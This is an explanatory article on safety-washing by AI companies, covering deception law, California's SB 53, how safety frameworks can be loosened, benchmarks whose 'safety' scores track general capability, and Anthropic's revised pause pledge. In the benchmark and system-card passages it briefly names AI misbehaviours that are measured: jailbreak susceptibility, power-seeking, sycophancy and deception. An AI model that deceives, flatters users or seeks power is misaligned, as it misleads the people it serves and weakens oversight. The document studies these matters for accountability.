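# Safety-washing in AI companies: how the meaning of safety commitments changes under competition

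## What safety-washing means and how AI companies state their safety commitments

Safety-washing means leading people to believe that a product, practice or company is safer than it is, or that a company cares more about safety than it does. The word is modeled on the older term "greenwashing", which means overselling one's care for the environment. In artificial intelligence (AI), it comes up mostly in connection with the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Meta. These companies publicly promise to build safe systems, and they also write the documents that define what "safe" requires of them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three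 have since revised their documents, sometimes adding protections and sometimes loosening or dropping them. To judge whether a revision amounts to safety-washing, one needs some idea of what the documents contain and a definition of the term that excludes some cases.

### The term and what it takes to prove it

In *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Scholl (2022) proposed the word for presenting AI projects as friendlier to alignment than they are. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Scholl expected the practice to become more common because alignment was attracting money and talent. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. According to Scholl, the oil company Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. A footnote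 warns that these figures come from a book hostile to Chevron. Scholl's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The word may be older than the post, since one reader replied that people working on AI ethics were already using it in 2018.

Scholl also discusses the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, and guesses that they do mild good on balance and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. So washing can coexist with real benefit and even with sincerity. A company cannot refute the charge by pointing to its safety team, and a critic cannot prove it by pointing to the company's profits. What counts is the distance between what the company claims and what it does. (A narrower use of the word, from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*,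 concerns benchmarks that report general capability as safety.)

Safety-washing resembles greenwashing in that the company knows the facts and outsiders can hardly check them. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) traces both greenwashing and inflated claims about AI to this information asymmetry. The analogy is weak on measurement, because anyone with the data can calculate a firm's carbon emissions, whereas researchers do not agree on how to make an advanced AI system safe or how to measure its safety. Critics can therefore use the term "safety-washing" to attack any approach to safety they dislike.

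Anyone who accuses a company of safety-washing should have to show that the company made a claim about safety, that its practice fell short of that claim, and that the gap misled an audience. A reckless company that made no such claim is not safety-washing, though it can be criticized for recklessness. A company that openly announces it has lowered its standards may also deserve criticism, but it has not misled the people who heard the announcement.

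US consumer law has a similar, well-developed test. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not need to show that a claim deceived anyone, and it treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. It judges the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This is a risk for companies that market their products as "safe", because the word can mean many things.

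The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration and honestly held opinion, so "We care deeply about safety" would make a poor case. The agency would have a much better case if a company falsely made a factual claim, such as "Outside experts test every model before release."

Regulators have begun to try this kind of argument against AI companies. In October 2026, at least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They allege, among other things, that the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The states still have to prove their case. The FTC confirmed its own investigation on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other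 companies over potential AI risks*. It has reportedly subpoenaed marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With both, the agency could compare what the companies claimed about safety with what they did.

### What a safety framework contains

AI companies make their most checkable safety claims in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. These frameworks were largely voluntary until California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained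 with more than 10^26 computing operations. The think tank Brookings estimates that roughly five to eight companies qualify. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon.

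The companies' frameworks are long and use different terms, but six parts contain most of their substance. A simplified example from an invented company, Northlight, can illustrate these parts.

| Part | What it settles | Northlight's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Which harm the rule is about | Biological weapons |
| Capability threshold | How much ability is too much | The model gives "significant help" to a novice trying to make a dangerous virus |
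| Test | How the company finds out | Forty novices write laboratory plans, half with the model and half with a search engine. The model crosses the threshold if its group scores at least twice as high |
| Safeguard | What the company must then have in place | No release until filters stop 99% of attempts by outside testers to get such help |
| Decision-maker | Who rules that the conditions hold | The chief safety officer, in writing |
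| Amendment clause | Who may change the rule, and how | The board, which must publish the new text with its reasons |

Readers tend to confuse the threshold with the test. "Significant help" could mean almost anything until the test defines it with a number, so whoever designs the test decides what the threshold means in practice. The amendment clause also matters, because a commitment that the board can rewrite at any time binds the company only until the board changes it.

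SB 53 regulates these parts unevenly. A developer must describe its thresholds, but it chooses them. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the provision sets no standard for that justification. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. In effect, California polices whether a company's conduct matches its framework but leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so anyone worried about changes in what the commitments mean has to track changes to the text.

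### Five ways a commitment can change

Suppose Northlight has a new model nearly ready and finds its rule inconvenient. It has five ways out.

| What Northlight does | How it looks |
|---|---|
| Redefines a term | The glossary now defines "release" as sale to the general public, so business customers can have the model before the filters work |
| Moves the threshold | The group with the model must now score five times as high, where twice used to be enough |
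| Adds a condition | The rule now applies "unless a rival already offers a model that gives similar help" |
| Reinterprets the wording | The text stays the same, but Northlight opens the model to a million subscribers as a "research preview" and says that a preview is not a release |
| Deletes text | The words "by outside testers" disappear, and Northlight now tests its own filters |

A company can end up releasing the same model to the same people whether it redefines a safety commitment or reinterprets it, but the two leave different evidence. Redefinition changes the text, so a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions shows it. Reinterpretation leaves the text unchanged, so outsiders notice it only if they know both what the commitment says and what the company did.

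The added condition in the table is a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. A framework can also include such a clause from the start. In that case, the commitment hasn't changed when the company invokes the clause, and any fair complaint is about how the company advertised the commitment.

A company can loosen a safety threshold without changing the number by changing what the model is compared with. Northlight might keep "twice as high" but let the comparison group use rival chatbots instead of a search engine. The measured difference would shrink, and a model that failed last year could pass. There is a reasonable argument for this change, since it measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' released models. But it also allows Northlight's models to become more dangerous as rivals' models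 do.

All five kinds of change can also tighten a rule. For example, Northlight could redefine "release" to include use by its own staff, or lower the required score to one and a half times. The classification describes what happened to a commitment, not whether the change was honest or wise.

### Why the word "safety" stretches

Safety frameworks at least have thresholds, but mission statements and advertisements rely mostly on the word "safety" alone. Its meaning is now far from the original engineering one, and many others besides AI companies contributed to the change.

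In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened in two ways, which they take from the psychologist Nick Haslam. Haslam observed in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against someone weaker. It later came to include milder cases, such as unrepeated or unintended acts, which Haslam called vertical creep, and different kinds of cases, such as adults shunning a colleague at work, which he called horizontal creep.

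Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for industrial electronics and cars. It defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They compare this definition with quotations from governments, research institutes and academics. "Safety" has expanded horizontally to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice (a British government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets) and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently takes control from it. It has also expanded vertically, from death, injury and trauma to milder harms such as anxiety, low mood and overdependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. The systems that safety engineers assessed in the past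 had fixed rules and clear boundaries, and could not hold a personalised conversation with a lonely teenager.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in using "safety" more broadly, because developers consider more of the harms they might cause and have to specify which ones they mean. But the broader use also causes disputes within the field, and the term risks losing any specific meaning. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the broader meaning is progress overall.

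The paper selects quotations rather than counting usage, so it shows that the wide senses exist but not how common they are or when they became dominant. It also compares safety engineers in general with people who work on AI, as a footnote acknowledges, so some of the apparent change in the word's meaning over time may be a difference between two professions that never used it the same way. Most of the people quoted are officials and researchers, which makes the paper poor evidence that companies stretched the word on purpose.

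Because the meaning of "safety" has been stretched, a company can put its effort into stopping a chatbot from insulting people and truthfully report progress on safety. Readers who take safety to mean preventing catastrophe will get the wrong idea, while those who think abusive output is the pressing problem will find the report accurate. Asking which harms each safety claim covers helps avoid this confusion.

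In the narrow engineering sense, a system is safe when its risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm, is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli note that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that every such decision involves value judgements. A company can therefore change what "safe" means by accepting more risk, even if its list of harms stays the same. Northlight did this when it went from twice to five times.

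In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present themselves as the natural candidates to make that judgement. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company, screened them for relevance, and ended with 75 documents, collected by July 2025. About half were blog-style updates. They used critical discourse analysis, which involves coding passages by theme and then asking how the language distributes power. Two of them developed the codes together on samples, and one then coded the whole set.

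De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society without making clear who would face consequences if something went wrong. The companies built authority by citing their technical expertise, ethical missions and committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, included the company's own chief executive, Sam Altman. Google said that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases, but conceded that some uses of AI are too consequential for companies alone to set the standards. All three companies described safety as continually evolving. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and Anthropic committed to keep adapting its frameworks as it learned from successes and failures. De and colleagues concluded that such language gives the companies leeway for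 failure.

This analysis is useful for understanding what companies claim, but it provides little evidence of what they do. De and colleagues read only public documents, so they cannot tell whether the companies did what they wrote, and they did not ask readers what the documents led them to believe. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise, and that a single collection of documents cannot show change over time. They also start from a broad idea of safety that covers inclusion, equitable access and accountability, so a company that is candid about using a narrow definition will look evasive.

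### Telling revision from washing

Anthropic's commitment to keep adapting its frameworks can be read as an escape clause or as ordinary good practice. The second reading is worth considering because the first frameworks set thresholds for models that did not yet exist, using tests that nobody had tried, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong. SB 53 requires an annual review for much the same reason. A framework that had not changed since 2023 would now be worrying, so revision alone does not show whether a company is acting in good faith.

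Northlight's move from twice to five times could have happened in two ways. In the first, no model is near the threshold. Northlight publishes data showing that novices with an ordinary textbook also score twice as high as those with a search engine, so the old test was flagging help that any library provides. It lists the change at the top of the new version and also tightens its rule on cyberattacks, where testing had found a gap. In the second, the new model scores three times as high in a test on Monday. Northlight publishes the revised framework on Thursday, with a note that it has "clarified its evaluation methodology", and its website still promises the strictest biological safeguards in the industry.

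The edit to the rule is the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether Northlight made the change before or after the result that would have triggered the old rule, whether it gave a reason that outsiders can check, and whether it announced the change or left others to find it. Whether several revisions loosen or tighten the rules is also evidence, since a company that is really learning should sometimes find that it was too lax. None of these signs is conclusive. A company can coincidentally find a valid reason for a change in the same week that the change becomes convenient, particularly when a rival is about to release a competing model.

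The website in the second history is the most important detail because it affects whether anyone was misled. If Northlight had taken the old promise down and explained why, people could still have called the new rule reckless, but they would have known what it was. It is harder to judge the case of an employee who joined, or a customer who signed, because of the original wording. If Northlight never meant to keep the promise, being open about the change when it happened would not help them. Showing that it never meant to would require evidence of what its executives intended when they made the promise.

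## Benchmarks that report general capability as safety

Some safety claims come with numbers that outsiders can test. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks carry safety labels such as "truthfulness" or "bias". In a study presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as the result of safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

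### One capability score per model

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which are trained to hold conversations, and 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They separately analysed 27 base models, which lack that training. All were openly available models of the time, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral.

To combine the 12 results into one number, they first rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a table of numbers varies most. It gives each benchmark a weight, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results:

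Capability scoreᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. Chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, with zero as the average of the models in the study. The score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'. A model that did well on one of the 12 benchmarks usually did well on the others.

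For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then oriented the scores so that higher meant safer and calculated:

Capability correlation = Spearman correlation (capability score, safety score), across all models

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, 0 if the rankings have no consistent relationship, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. As a check, the researchers also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

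What counts as a high correlation is partly a matter of judgement. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two similar American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.82, and that their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average.

### What they found in 2024

These were some of the results for chat models:

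| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resists machine-generated jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) | −0.28 |
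| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers used it in experiments on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. The experiments may have been about safety, but the benchmark is a reading test. ETHICS has a similar problem, since a model can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway. Benchmarks of what models tend to do, such as MACHIAVELLI, gave very different results from this test of moral knowledge. (Members of the team had built some of these benchmarks themselves, including ETHICS, which did badly, and MACHIAVELLI and HarmBench, which did well.)

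Small differences in a benchmark's design can change how its scores correlate with capability. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks ambiguous questions to which the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. Scores on these had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. BBQ also asks "disambiguated" questions, where the passage supplies the missing fact and the model only has to read it, and scores on these had a correlation of 0.77. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind cited higher scores on the disambiguated questions as a safety result for its Gemma models.

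In one case the mathematics shows exactly how capability gets in. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident, which is useful for anyone deciding when to trust it. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero. But the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and about 0.05 for the stronger one. The stronger model therefore appears about five times better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Among chat models, Brier performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, correlated with accuracy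 at 0.96. A measure that uses only the calibration term correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

### A worked example

Suppose Northlight, the invented company, releases a new model and compares it with its previous model and three rivals on a truthfulness benchmark.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness score | Score expected from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | −3 | 42 | 42 |
| Northlight 1 | −1 | 55 | 54 |
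| Rival B | 0 | 58 | 60 |
| Rival C | 1 | 67 | 66 |
| Northlight 2 | 3 | 78 | 78 |

Northlight announces that its safety research has made the new model 23 points more truthful. The models rank in the same order on capability and truthfulness, so the capability correlation is 1. A straight line fitted to the four older models gives an expected truthfulness score of 60 + 6 × capability. Northlight 2 is 4 points more capable than Northlight 1, so its truthfulness should have risen by 24 points without any special effort, 1 point more than it did. The new model does give fewer false answers, but these numbers provide no evidence that the safety research contributed.

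Suppose Northlight 2 also scores 75 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, where the four older models scored between 55 and 62 with no trend by capability. Capability alone would predict a score of about 60. Northlight could fairly credit the other 15 points to its safety work, if the test is sound.

Ren and colleagues report only the correlation between benchmark scores and general capability, which describes a benchmark rather than a particular model. Judging a company's announcement also requires subtracting the score predicted by the model's general capability from its actual score. That prediction comes from a line fitted across models, which can easily be wrong when there are only a handful of them.

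### Where safety-washing comes from, and a rule against it

Ren and colleagues describe three processes that produce safety-washing. The first is association, where people label research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, even if they would consider the same work ordinary capability research had it come from someone else. The second is public relations, where companies under public or regulatory pressure report safety scores that correlate with general capability to look responsible. The third is grant-seeking, where researchers describe capability work as safety work because funders want to pay for safety. These processes are plausible, but the correlations can't show how common any of them is.

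Commercial incentives give some further reason to expect the problem. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They placed 39% in a category about improving how models learn from human feedback, and found none about risks from interactions between AI systems. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Useful research can still be safety research, and Delaney and colleagues note there is no clear boundary between safety and capability work. Their count also excludes unpublished research.

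Ren and colleagues propose that developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, meaning that safety improved by more than the gain in general capability would have brought. They also want anyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. They have little faith in norms about how to use a benchmark, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, because researchers have ignored such norms before. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as the calibration term does on its own.

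### Does the argument hold up?

A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. A medical chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer for patients, whether the improvement comes from a safety team or a bigger model. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study's companion post on the Alignment Forum, accepts this. It argues that problems which shrink as models improve will get solved regardless, so safety researchers should spend their limited time and computing power on the rest.

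That is a good answer to the question of what to research, but it is less helpful on what companies may say. "Our new model makes fewer factual errors" is true and useful to customers even if the improvement is entirely due to scale. "Our safety research reduced factual errors" is a claim about the cause, so the rule fully applies. "Our new model is safer" falls in between, because some risks grow while others shrink. In the WMDP results, more capable models score higher on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may count as less safe, because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon.

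Correlation across models also doesn't establish that capability caused the better scores. Richer developers might train larger models and also spend more on safety, which could produce the same correlation. The base models offer a partial check because they haven't had the later training where much safety work happens. Among them, TruthfulQA and ETHICS still each correlated with capability at 0.70, and QuALITY at 0.91, so extra safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

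A correlation also doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead, and Ren and colleagues don't say that it does. They write that developers can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not", and that many benchmarks inadvertently capture capability. They measure how easily a company could use a benchmark for safety-washing. Whether a particular company has done so depends on what it claimed about its scores.

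Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero. The size of the gain also matters. If a benchmark's scores barely differ between models, nobody can advertise much of an improvement, even if the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues account for this with a second quantity, the slope, but a reader of the companion post complained that they never define it in their methods section.

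Finally, a benchmark's correlation with general capability can change. The companion post says that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and it predicts that sycophancy will also become more tied to scale. A benchmark that isolated a safety problem in 2024 may be a capability test by now, which is why Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking these correlations as training methods change.

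### Later studies

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published the closest thing to a repeat, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or bunched-up scores. They found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had larger correlations, ignoring sign, with capability benchmarks than with one another. The average difference was small (0.04), but it also appeared among models released since October 2024 (0.06).

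Desai and colleagues confirm the problem with BBQ, a bias benchmark. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks. If a passage says that a man and a woman go to the gym together, and a model is asked which of them is strong, it may answer "the man" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. This affects company reporting because BBQ accuracy is the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026).

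Other work suggests that "safety" covers too many things to judge as one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained the results much better than one. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' inclination towards risky behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This weak correlation fits the gap Ren and colleagues saw between moral knowledge and behaviour.

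The method is fragile because the correlations can change with the scoring rule and the set of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested R-Judge, a benchmark on which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. One score, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Another, which counts only how many harmless records the model recognises as harmless, correlated at 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had results for only nine models, before they expanded to 20. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, but eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so they had fewer than 26 independent cases.

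*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and at first found that attacks succeeded less often where general ability was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. Removing each model's and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. This is only limited evidence against Ren and colleagues' findings, because removing the averages also removes the differences between models, which are what they study. But it shows that a model doesn't reliably become harder to attack in the languages it handles better, as one might expect if ability itself made models harder to attack.

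In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asks how much work it takes to keep a larger model equally safe. Canale proposes the relationship B = aNᵅ, where B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target and N is the model's size. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers, so large models took no more effort than small ones. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, but this measure avoids one weakness of the correlation method because it tests the same safety training at every size.

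### Applying the rule to recent system cards

Anthropic's 2026 releases are a useful test because the company reported flat or mixed safety results while capability rose. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, Anthropic said the level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, was low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In the system card for Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic reported that the model exceeded Opus 4.8 in cyber capabilities and performed comparably in evaluations of areas such as child safety and bias.

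Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, was the most capable publicly available model at its release, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong.

None of these statements breaks the rule, since none presents a capability gain as a safety gain. It is harder to tell whether "similar to Opus 4.8" is good news. If scores on Anthropic's alignment assessment tend to fall as models become more capable, as sycophancy scores did in 2024, holding them level took safety work. If they tend to rise, as ETHICS scores did, a level result means safety fell behind capability. To find out which, outsiders would need scores on the same assessment for many models, preferably from several companies.

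## Anthropic's pledge to pause development

Critics have a stronger case against Anthropic over its pledge to pause development than over its benchmark scores. From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training and releasing more capable models if it lacked the safeguards those models required. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026, and explained why the same day. Debate since then has focused less on the change itself than on how binding the pledge had been and whether Anthropic let people believe it was more binding than it was.

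### What the early versions required

The first RSP described levels of capability and matched each to a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that under this policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

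Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but changed how Anthropic would decide whether it applied. The company would make a case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, rather than run tests fixed in advance. Anthropic said it did this because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025, gives the most detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If a new model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, and the matching ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could approve a stopgap that gave the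 same level of assurance. Examples include blocking certain answers or sending biology questions to a weaker model. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was poor security, delete its weights. It also would not train another model of equal or greater ability. If a model already in training reached that level, Anthropic would "pause training until" it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

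Anthropic's pledge to pause training applied only until the model's weights were protected from theft. A footnote allowed training to continue after that, even if the filters against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic also expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions. It had not yet written the safeguards for more dangerous models, but it promised to specify them before training or deploying any model that needed them.

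### The exception for rivals

Anthropic always allowed itself to loosen its rules in some circumstances because of what others were doing, but those circumstances broadened over time. Version 1.0 allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", which would not have included an ordinary competitor with weak filters. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help to stop it.

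Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to ordinary competitors. It could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

Suppose that a month before Anthropic finishes a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, a rival releases a similar one with weak filters. Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were complete, but version 2.0 would have let it cite the rival's release and go ahead with weaker safeguards.

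Anthropic did little to publicize the broader exception. Its changelog for version 2.0, reprinted in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes eleven notable changes, including a longer interval between evaluations, but the broader exception is not among them. In the same entry, Anthropic assures readers that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

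| Version | If safeguards were not ready | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause development and deployment | Anthropic could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
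| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use a stopgap, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals are careful |

### How version 3.0 works

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

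| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly likelier |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security good enough to resist state-level thieves |
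| Automating the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make an argument that also covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and the model's own behaviour |

The two columns differ little for the least dangerous models, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, but a lot for the most dangerous. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

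Appendix A of the policy lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. Two of its promises include a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but this promise does not necessarily include a delay.

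Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the case that worries it most. In this case, three companies are about to finish equally capable models, and Anthropic and one rival are careful but the other rival is not. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Each promise also requires clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, so Anthropic is not bound when it lacks that evidence. Companies keep much of this information secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell which situation it is in.

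### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses and the rest continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies determine the pace of development. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

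Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) instead says the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

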